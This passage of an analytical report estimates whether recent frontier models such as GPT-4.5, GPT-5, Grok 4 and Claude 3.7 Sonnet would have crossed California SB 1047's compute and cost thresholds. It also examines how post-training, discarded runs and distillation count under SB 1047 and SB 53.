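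By the same logic, the reasoning version of Grok 3, which xAI previewed in February, was probably not a separate covered model. xAI says that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used more than ten times the compute of earlier efforts. If Grok 4's stage used at most 8.8 × 10^25 operations, Grok 3's used less than 9 × 10^24, under a third of the fine-tuning threshold. xAI also said at the launch that Grok 3's training was continuing, so a later update could have been large enough, but xAI has published no evidence of one.

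More of the law would have applied to Grok 4 than to Grok 3 because of when it was trained. xAI wrote that it saw the potential for much more reinforcement learning while working on Grok 3's reasoning version, and it then used the full 200,000-chip Colossus cluster for this. That work almost certainly began in 2025, after the act would have taken effect. If Grok 4 had a separate pre-training run, that probably began in 2025 too, since Grok 3 had occupied Colossus until January. As a new covered model, Grok 4 would have been subject to the act's duties before training as well as those before release.

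## GPT-4.5: estimates on both sides of the compute trigger

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It called GPT-4.5 its largest model but gave no figure for compute, parameters or training data, and outside estimates fall on both sides of the compute trigger. Epoch AI inferred 6.4 × 10^25 operations from the model's test scores, which is below the trigger. OpenAI has described a tenfold step over GPT-4, which suggests about 2 × 10^26 operations, above the trigger. Epoch AI has also estimated ranges for the size of the training cluster and the length of the run, and the middle of those ranges implies 2 × 10^26 or somewhat more.

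GPT-4.5 probably crossed the trigger, because the hardware evidence is better than the evidence from test scores. But this is much less certain than it is for Grok 3.

### OpenAI's tenfold step over GPT-4

OpenAI has mostly hinted at a tenfold increase in compute rather than stating it directly. In an interview with Kantrowitz on the day of the release (*OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, 2025), Chen said of GPT-4.5, "This is the point that lies at that next order of magnitude." OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), ends with a similar claim, "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities." The model's name is also consistent with a tenfold increase. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI has historically used about 100 times more compute for each whole-number version of GPT, so half a version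 would be a factor of ten.

Ten times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is 2.1 × 10^26 operations, about twice the trigger. By that estimate, GPT-4.5 would have exceeded the trigger if it used more than about 4.8 times GPT-4's compute.

However, Chen did not clearly separate compute from efficiency. When he explained the name, he described what an order of magnitude of improvement in compute "and in efficiency improvements" would bring. If the two together made up the factor of ten, an efficiency gain of more than 2.1 times would put GPT-4.5 below the trigger. For example, if efficiency doubled each year over the two years between the releases, GPT-4.5 would have used 2.5 times GPT-4's compute, or about 5 × 10^25 operations.

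This reading is possible but strained. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, considers a fourfold efficiency gain per year. Two years at that rate would multiply efficiency by 16, so GPT-4.5 would have needed fewer operations than GPT-4 to reach a tenfold combined gain from compute and efficiency. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of it as "a very large and compute-intensive model".

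In the system card, which describes the model's testing, OpenAI (2025) instead credits GPT-4.5 with "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Taken literally, this describes how much OpenAI got out of each operation and is not evidence of how many operations the company used. But it may be a loose description of the same tenfold step.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had a few days' early access, made the most direct statement about GPT-4.5's compute. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes him as writing that the model had ten times more pre-training compute than GPT-4. Karpathy may have known this from OpenAI, but he gives no source in the quoted passage.

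Other versions of the tenfold figure are guesswork. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* gets to ten by assuming five times the parameters and twice the data, and acknowledges that such estimates are "not based on any released numbers." It also suggests about 600 billion active parameters, which is about twice, rather than five times, the 280 billion given for GPT-4 in the reports that tmychow relies on. Those reports also give 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4. With twice that data, 600 billion active parameters would come to 9.4 × 10^25 operations, just under the trigger, whereas a full fivefold increase in active parameters would give 2.2 × 10^26.

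### Benchmark imputation and its validation

Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10^25 comes from benchmark imputation. For each test, such as the general-knowledge exam MMLU or the graduate-level science test GPQA, Epoch AI fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, rises and flattens again near the top. A simple curve of this kind is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (log C − m)))

C is training compute, m is the value of log C at which a model gets half the questions right, and k sets how steeply scores rise. Turning the formula round gives the compute that matches a given score:

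log C = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Each test gives its own value for C, and Epoch AI takes the median.

The inversion becomes unreliable as scores approach 100 percent. An increase from 95 to 96 percent changes the estimate of log C almost six times as much as an increase from 50 to 51 percent, so a few badly worded questions can shift the estimate substantially. Estimates can also differ between tests. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 71.4 to 53.6 percent on GPQA, but only by 85.1 to 81.5 percent on a multilingual knowledge test.

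In its check on models whose compute is known, Epoch AI removed one model at a time, and also removed the Llama 3 family as a group. The last column here is calculated from Epoch AI's results.

| Model removed | True operations | Estimate from scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
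| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | too low by a factor of 1.5 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | too low by a factor of 2.1 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The method's mean error, a factor of 2.2 in either direction, would put GPT-4.5 between 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A factor of 5.0, the top of the method's 90 percent range, would put it between 1.3 × 10^25 and 3.2 × 10^26. The model crossed the trigger if the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.6 or more, which is less than the method's mean error.

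The largest model in the check used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so an estimate for GPT-4.5 has to extend the curves past the point where Epoch AI tested them. Five of the seven estimates in the check were too high, which might suggest that GPT-4.5 used even less than 6.4 × 10^25 operations, but that pattern may not hold for larger models.

Epoch AI declined to impute the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the method tends to overestimate the compute of newer models, but it imputed a figure for GPT-4.5, which came out the same month. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if OpenAI had finished training GPT-4.5 the previous September, because the age of the training techniques matters more than the release date.

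Reasoning models are a worse problem for this method. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3 percent and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7 percent. A single curve for both would assign far more training compute to o3-mini, although Epoch AI thinks it probably used less than 10^25 operations. The method can at least be applied to GPT-4.5, because it answers without a long chain of reasoning. But as more developers turn to reasoning models, there are fewer recent models to use in fitting the curves.

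The estimate could also be too low. Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because it expected models such as GPT-4o to be more efficient than Llama 3. If GPT-4.5 gained less from each training operation than those models did, the curves underestimate its training compute.

A second analysis of test scores makes this possibility look realistic. tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released over eight months, and assumed that GPT-4.5 had used 2.5 × 10^26 operations. GPT-4.5's scores were on or above the trend. The scores alone can't show whether GPT-4.5 used the higher total and was about as efficient as Llama 3, or used the lower total and was about four times as efficient. At the fourfold annual gain mentioned earlier, that difference in efficiency is one year of progress.

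### The cluster estimate

In an analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5 from the hardware rather than from its own figure of 6.4 × 10^25 operations. It said it had more evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations. The cluster was probably Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, whose size Epoch AI judged from satellite images and an outside estimate. Its ranges, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

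The low ends work out as follows:

40,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 86 million GPU-hours

86 million GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 40% = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

At $1.50 an hour, this would have cost $130 million. The next table repeats this calculation for the high end and the middle (geometric mean) of each range.

| | Low ends | Middle | High ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
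| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| GPU-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Operations at 40% utilisation | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^26 |
| Operations at 30% utilisation | 9.2 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation needed to reach 10^26 | 33% | 15% | 7% |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |

The low and high columns overstate the uncertainty. There is a one in ten chance that the cluster was smaller than 40,000 chips, and a one in ten chance that the run was shorter than 90 days. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in a hundred. Larger clusters may even go with shorter runs, since a developer with more chips can finish a planned run sooner.

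A fairer range comes from assuming that each input is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor. Combining the inputs this way gives a 10th to 90th percentile range of 107 million to 320 million GPU-hours, or 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilisation. The corresponding cost is roughly $200 million to $750 million. On these assumptions, the chance that GPT-4.5 stayed below the compute trigger is about 1 percent if utilisation was 40 percent, 6 percent if it was 30 percent, and 26 percent if it was 20 percent.

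Utilisation therefore matters more than the number of chips, and there is some reason to think it was low. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a discussion of the training in which OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute: "We had to go to multicluster training". Transformer describes training across several data centres as less efficient. With the middle values for chips and days, utilisation of 15 to 35 percent would give between 9.9 × 10^25 and 2.3 × 10^26 operations. But if OpenAI used more than one site, a count of the chips in Goodyear might miss some of the hardware.

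OpenAI may also have discarded some of the training. Chen told Kantrowitz that the company often stops its large runs, analyses them and restarts them, and that GPT-4.5 was not unusual in this. The cluster estimate includes chip time spent on discarded training, even though that training did not contribute to the released model. The bill did not specify whether it would have counted towards the trigger.

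### Which estimate deserves the most weight

The central values of the score-based estimate and the cluster estimate are hard to reconcile. Even with 40,000 chips running for only 90 days, a total of 6.4 × 10^25 operations would mean 21 percent utilisation. Middle values for both would mean about 10 percent, which is implausibly low for pre-training.

Epoch AI's more recent work is also hard to reconcile with its score-based figure. Its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 operations gives 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, yet its entry for Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model. In a September 2025 article, Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5's training cost to be slightly below Grok 4's, which it put at around $500 million. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40 percent utilisation, 6.4 × 10^25 operations would cost only about $90 million, while $400 million would pay for 2.8 × 10^26. The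 same article uses a round figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, and even that would pay for 1.1 × 10^26 operations at 30 percent utilisation.

In May 2025, Epoch AI stated that Grok 3 was the first model in its dataset trained with more than 10^26 operations. Grok 3 came out ten days before GPT-4.5, so that statement would be true whether or not GPT-4.5 also exceeded 10^26.

The cluster estimate at 30 percent utilisation and the imputed figure, with its mean error of 2.2, can be roughly combined by weighting each by its precision. The result is about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, with a 10 percent chance that the total was below the trigger. At 20 percent utilisation, that chance rises to about a third. The calculation assumes Epoch AI's ranges are accurate, and it would understate the uncertainty if, for example, many of the chips in Goodyear were doing other work. It also leaves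 out OpenAI's tenfold step, which suggests a total above the trigger but has no measurable error.

The cost trigger was easier to meet. Even the low ends of the estimates come to $130 million, and at 30 percent utilisation that run would have passed the cost trigger but missed the compute trigger. To pass the compute trigger but miss the cost trigger at $1.50 an hour, a run would have needed more than 42 percent utilisation and fewer than 67 million GPU-hours. However, the legal test used average cloud prices at the start of training, so the answer depends partly on the rental price of an H100 in spring 2024.

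### Duties for a model trained in 2024 and released in 2025

Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training likely began in May 2024 and ended in September. If so, OpenAI started the run before the legislature passed SB 1047 on 28 and 29 August, and finished it around the time of the veto. Other evidence on the dates is weak. *On GPT-4.5*, a commentary on the release, mentions speculation that training had finished in summer 2024. Even if these dates are wrong, a run of at least 90 days that ended before the February release must have begun by the end of November, before the act could have taken effect on 1 January 2025.

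If GPT-4.5 was a covered model, the duties under the California Legislature's final text would have applied as follows.

| Duty | When it fell due | Application to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, shutdown capability, safety and security protocol | Before training began | None, since training began in 2024 |
| Risk assessment, test records, safeguards, means of tracing harm to the model | Before release | Due by 27 February 2025 |
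| Ban on use or release at unreasonable risk | Continuous | From 1 January 2025 |
| Statement of compliance to the Attorney General | Within 30 days of release, then yearly while in use | First due by 29 March 2025 |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours of learning of one | From 1 January 2025 |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 1 January 2026 | From 2026 |

Later work on the model would not have brought back the lapsed duties. OpenAI may well have continued post-training into 2025, but this would have created a new covered model only if it passed the fine-tuning thresholds, including a cost of $10 million. Epoch AI uses an illustrative figure of $2 million for the cost of GPT-4.5's post-training.

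Developers had to write a safety and security protocol before training, so on a literal reading OpenAI would never have had to write one for GPT-4.5. But the statement of compliance had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harms, and a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider the protocol's quality. OpenAI would therefore still have had good reason to adopt one, and the eight weeks between 1 January and the release would have been enough to adapt its existing safety framework.

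OpenAI had also done much of the testing for critical harms that the bill would have required before release. It ran automated tests during training and on the finished model, and rated the model's overall risk as medium. GPT-4.5 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In hacking exercises, it solved 53 percent of high-school-level challenges and 2 percent of professional ones. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to an earlier version for seven days. The bill would have gone further by requiring OpenAI to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, though OpenAI would not have had to publish them.

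The duties tied to continued use might not have lasted long. tmychow notes that a month and a half after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced plans to retire it, and OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* now recommends other models to developers. The yearly statements would have stopped once the model was no longer in commercial or public use. OpenAI would still have had to keep its test records for five more years and report any theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) within 72 hours of learning of it.

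## GPT-5: a flagship model probably below the compute trigger

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as its new leading model. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many practical tasks, including coding and search, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 5 × 10^25 operations, which is half the compute trigger and perhaps a quarter of what GPT-4.5 took. If that is roughly right, SB 1047 would not have covered GPT-5, although it would probably have covered the weaker GPT-4.5.

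There is less evidence about GPT-5's training compute than about GPT-4.5's. OpenAI gave no figure for GPT-5's compute, parameters or data, and no one has identified a cluster or training period from which to calculate the compute. It can't be estimated from benchmark scores either, because GPT-5 reasons at length before answering. The estimate therefore relies on an argument about how OpenAI probably built the model.

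### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI started from a smaller base model than GPT-4.5, a base model being what pre-training produces. It then allows for reinforcement learning worth anywhere from 10 to 200 percent of the pre-training compute. The total is:

training compute = pre-training compute × (1 + reinforcement learning share)

The next table applies this to four illustrative sizes of pre-training run.

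| Pre-training | Total with 10% | Total with 50% | Total with 100% | Total with 200% | Share needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 400% |
| 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 233% |
| 4 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 150% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 100% |

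If pre-training used 3 × 10^25 operations, the top of Epoch AI's range gives a total of 9 × 10^25, just under the trigger. If it used 5 × 10^25, reinforcement learning of the same size would bring the total to exactly 10^26. The bill required more than 10^26, so the model would not have been covered, but any additional training compute would have put it over.

The geometric mean of the range from 10 to 200 percent is about 45 percent. Combined with the median total of 5 × 10^25, that implies pre-training compute of roughly 3.5 × 10^25, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. GPT-5 would therefore have crossed the trigger if OpenAI used a somewhat larger base and put an unusually large share into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks the total was probably below 10^26, which seems right, but the median is only a factor of two below that, a small margin for an estimate of this kind.

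Training a small model can also take a lot of compute if the developer uses enough data. By the counting formula, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations in pre-training alone. That is more than five times the 30 trillion tokens Meta described for the Llama 4 family, so it would be surprising, but OpenAI has disclosed nothing that rules it out.

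GPT-5 may well have cost more than $100 million to train despite missing the compute trigger, because reinforcement learning performs fewer operations per chip-hour than pre-training. If pre-training took 3.5 × 10^25 operations at 25 percent utilisation and reinforcement learning took 1.5 × 10^25 at 10 percent, the two stages would have needed about 81 million GPU-hours on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $160 million. The cost alone would not have brought GPT-5 under the bill, because a model had to meet both triggers.

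### Why OpenAI scaled post-training instead

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train reasoning models that made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI judges that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

Scaling up pre-training took far more compute than scaling up post-training. If pre-training takes 3 × 10^25 operations and post-training takes 1 percent of that, tripling pre-training adds 6 × 10^25 operations and tripling post-training adds only 6 × 10^23. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute by about a factor of ten and keep the same performance. It calls this a rough estimate based on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

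This explains how a smaller model could beat GPT-4.5, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes that mostly to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of experimentation and specially prepared data, and each experiment takes longer on a larger model. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, which it would have seen as a disaster. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

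Transformer also cites a shortage of chips. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier versions, its training would have needed about 10^27 operations. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of that size would have occupied about half of them for three months. The company also needed its GPUs for experiments and for serving users.

The shortage is a good explanation for why OpenAI did not use ten times the trigger, but a weaker one for why it would have stayed below the trigger. A tenth of that fleet, if the chips were H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. OpenAI probably had enough compute for a run above the trigger, but it could get a better model with less, and a law based on total operations would not have covered that model.

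### o1, o3 and the later GPT-5 releases

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models were probably further below the trigger than GPT-5. In its analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI presumes that the o-series, including o1 and a December 2024 preview of o3, was built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It assumes that the additional training took between 1 and 30 percent of the base models' compute. Its range for GPT-4o is 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations. The high ends of both ranges give a total of 6.5 × 10^25 operations for a model built on GPT-4o.

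OpenAI released the finished o3 in April 2025 and may have trained it further than the preview. Epoch AI gives no figure for o3 in its list of models above 10^25 operations, but elsewhere names it among the leading models that used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, o3 therefore used less than about 6.3 × 10^25 operations.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, again without giving compute figures. These models are harder to place than GPT-5 because reinforcement learning was growing so quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, although it doubted that the pace could last much beyond a year. If GPT-5 used 4 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and a tenth of that for reinforcement learning, a successor four months later with the same pre-training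 and ten times the reinforcement learning would total 8 × 10^25. If GPT-5's reinforcement learning was instead half the size of its pre-training, the successor would total 2.4 × 10^26. The later releases could therefore fall on either side of the 10^26 trigger, if the law counted reinforcement learning at all.

### Whether post-training counted under SB 1047

The totals above assume that pre-training and post-training count together. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) leaves some room to dispute this, because it covered models "trained using" more than 10^26 operations without saying which stages of training counted. Its fine-tuning provisions applied only to models that were already covered, so OpenAI's post-training of an uncovered base model either counted as part of training or did not count at all.

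A lawyer could argue that only pre-training compute counts, because the bill defined a developer as someone who performs the "initial training" of a covered model, and the first set of duties fell due before the developer began "to initially train" it. The cost rule supports the same reading, since it used prices at "the start of training", as if there were one continuous run. Counting later reinforcement learning could also make a model covered long after the deadline for the first duties had passed, for example if a developer finished pre-training at 5 × 10^25 operations and decided a year later to do much more reinforcement learning.

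"Initial" training can't simply mean pre-training, because the same definition lists fine-tuning an existing covered model as one of two ways a developer can perform the initial training of a covered model. It more plausibly means whichever stage of training first produces a particular covered model. The bill also described model weights as numbers "adjusted through training", and reinforcement learning adjusts them just as pre-training does.

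Leaving out post-training would also have been odd, because a developer could have pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, added ten times as much reinforcement learning, and stayed outside the law with a total of almost 10^27. At least one contemporary reader counted post-training. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, described the $100 million threshold as "including your fine-tuning costs", using "fine-tuning" in its ordinary sense.

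The drafting history slightly supports treating post-training as part of training. According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of any trained model. Under that wording, post-training a small base model would have been fine-tuning, which made it easier to argue that it was separate from training. The final text narrowed the definition, which removed the basis for that argument, though the legislature may have had other reasons for the change.

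Counting compute from the whole training process therefore seems the better reading, though the choice matters for GPT-5 only if the total was over 10^26 operations. The total was probably about half that, so SB 1047 probably would not have covered GPT-5 even on this reading. If only pre-training counted, GPT-5 is very unlikely to have passed the trigger.

The choice of base model mattered more than either reading. If OpenAI had applied 3.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 was covered, the result would have been a new covered model under the fine-tuning route. The same amount of reinforcement learning on a base model trained with 3.5 × 10^25 operations would have brought the total to only 7 × 10^25, and the resulting model would not have been covered.

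The bill also regulated models rather than products. *GPT 5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in February 2025 that GPT-5 would be a system integrating much of the company's technology, including o3. If a product passes requests between several models, the bill's definition has no provision for adding their training compute together, so each model would have had to cross the triggers separately.

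An early draft of the bill might have covered GPT-5 anyway. According to the California Senate's analysis, that draft had an alternative to the 10^26-operation test that covered models of comparable performance. GPT-5 outperformed a model that had probably used more than 10^26 operations, so it would have been a natural candidate.

### SB 53's wording on later training

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but settles whether post-training counts. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Crowell & Moring, in *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* (2025),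 and the Future of Privacy Forum, in *California’s SB 53*, both interpret the total as cumulative.

GPT-5's compute total is therefore the same under SB 53 as on the broader reading of SB 1047, but under SB 53 it can grow from one release to the next. If a developer keeps training the same underlying model, each update adds to the total, so a model that starts at 5 × 10^25 operations becomes what SB 53 calls a frontier model once later updates add more than another 5 × 10^25.

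SB 53 also addresses timing by covering a developer who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute, so a company's plans can bring it under the law before it reaches the threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can verify this. Outsiders cannot easily verify a cumulative compute total when the developer publishes neither the size of the base model nor the amount of reinforcement learning.

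The new wording could support either reading of the old bill. The legislature may have been clarifying what it had always meant by training, or it may have been closing a gap it noticed later.

### Experiments and discarded runs

Most of the compute used to develop a model goes to work other than its final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. Press reports put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion. The research figure was spread over several years, and Epoch AI took it to mean about $2 billion of actual spending in 2024. The reported figures come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the final quarter.

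Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, or about $500 million, went to the final runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

At $2 per GPU-hour, $4.5 billion buys 2.25 billion hours. Even at 10 percent utilisation, H100s would perform 8 × 10^26 operations in that time, eight times the compute trigger of 10^26. Denain and Wu warn that spending is a poor guide to the number of operations, because chips used for experiments spend more time idle. But average utilisation would have had to be close to 1 percent for the total to fall below the trigger.

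The bill almost certainly did not count all of this. Its trigger was based on the computing used to train a particular model, and an experiment trains a different model, usually a much smaller one. If the bill had counted everything, the trigger would have measured a company's research budget. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that disclosed its accounts when it listed in Hong Kong, spent $216 million on research and training compute in a year. At $2 an hour and 30 percent utilisation, that would be about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Denain and Wu estimate that only 12.3 percent of the money went to final runs.

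GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks the whole effort behind GPT-5 probably took more. OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025.

It is less clear whether discarded training counts. If a developer stops a run and restarts from a saved copy of the model, the training before the save still affected the final weights, so it seems natural to count it. The training between the save and the stop did not, so the developer could reasonably leave it out. A run that fails completely produces no released model, but the unreleased model could itself have been covered if it passed both triggers before the run failed.

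### Synthetic data and distillation

A developer can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the compute used to train the larger model should then count toward the smaller model's total. It raises this as a general difficulty and does not claim that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on data from GPT-4.5.

Generating training data with another model usually adds little compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 300 billion active parameters could generate a trillion tokens with about 6 × 10^23 operations, under 1 percent of the trigger. Counting the compute used to train the larger model could change the answer. If GPT-4.5 had supplied some of GPT-5's data and its roughly 2 × 10^26 training operations counted, GPT-5 would have exceeded the trigger no matter how little compute OpenAI used on it directly. But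 those operations would then also count toward every other model that learned from GPT-4.5, including very small ones, and it is hard to read the words "trained using" that way.

Reinforcement learning raises a version of the same problem within a single run, because the model generates the answers it trains on. If it trains on every answer once, generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token and training takes about six, so generation is a quarter of the total. If the developer keeps only one answer in four, generation rises to 57 percent of the total. These answers have no purpose except to train the model, so the case for counting the compute used to generate them is much stronger than the case for counting an older model's training. Excluding that compute would noticeably lower the totals for GPT-5.

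SB 1047 had a clearer gap for distillation, in which a developer trains a model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could have distilled a larger model to make GPT-5 faster and cheaper, though again there is no evidence here that it did. The bill extended some duties to derivatives of covered models, but every kind of derivative it listed was a copy of the original, whether unmodified, altered or combined with other software. A distilled model is not a copy, because it has its own weights. Training it doesn't adjust the larger model's weights either, so the bill's provision on fine-tuned models would not have applied.

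Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Under SB 1047, a model trained this way would have been judged on its own training compute, even if the model it learned from was covered.

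## Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro: too little disclosed to decide

Nobody outside Anthropic and Google can say with confidence whether Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the compute threshold. Two smaller Claude models are much easier to classify because Anthropic has said roughly what they cost to train.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and what a cost implies

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. *A new generation of AIs*, a post in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, at first grouped it with Grok 3 among models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Mollick corrected the post after Anthropic told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

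From the cost, Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25. The conversion runs the cost formula backwards:

training compute = (cost ÷ price per GPU-hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch AI's list does not give the price and utilisation behind its range, but ordinary values come close to reproducing it. At $2 an hour, $20 million buys 10 million hours on an H100. At 30 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak:

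10 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 30% = 1.1 × 10^25 operations

The top of the range requires more generous assumptions, such as $85 million spent at $1.50 an hour with 50 percent utilisation. The next table shows how much the answer depends on each input.

| Training cost | $3 an hour, 30% utilisation | $2 an hour, 40% utilisation | $1.50 an hour, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 7.1 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
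| $40 million | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| $80 million | 2.8 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |

All of these totals are below the compute trigger, though the last is only just below it. They are based on 16-bit arithmetic. If Anthropic trained in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the totals would double, and $80 million could buy more than 10^26 operations.

The stated cost, "a few tens of millions," is also below the bill's cost trigger on any reading, so the model would have fallen outside the bill whatever its compute.

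However, the bill priced computing at the market average, and Anthropic may have been quoting what it actually paid. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably paid less in 2024 than the usual rate for a one-year H100 rental, because of multi-year discounts and its use of cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. If it paid $1.50 an hour when the average was $2.50, spending of $60 million would count as $100 million under the bill. That would buy 40 million GPU-hours. To perform 10^26 operations in that time, the chips would have had to run at 70 percent of their 16-bit peak or 35 percent of their 8-bit peak, and the 8-bit rate is achievable. It is still very unlikely that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been covered, because the spending would have to be near the high end, the discount large, the training done in 8-bit arithmetic, and Anthropic's direct statement about 10^26 wrong.

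Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same range. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in January 2025, he called it a mid-sized model and declined to give an exact figure. He said it was trained nine to twelve months earlier, which would be early 2024.

Epoch AI separately estimated, from the model's test scores, that training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. At $2.50 an hour, a plausible price for early 2024, and 40 percent utilisation, this would have cost about $63 million, which fits what Amodei said. Reaching 10^26 operations would have cost about $176 million. Test scores and a chief executive's account of his company's spending can both mislead, but for different reasons, so their agreement is better evidence than either alone.

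Amodei also denied a rumour that a larger or more expensive model had been involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If he is right, there was no teacher model whose compute could arguably be added to the total.

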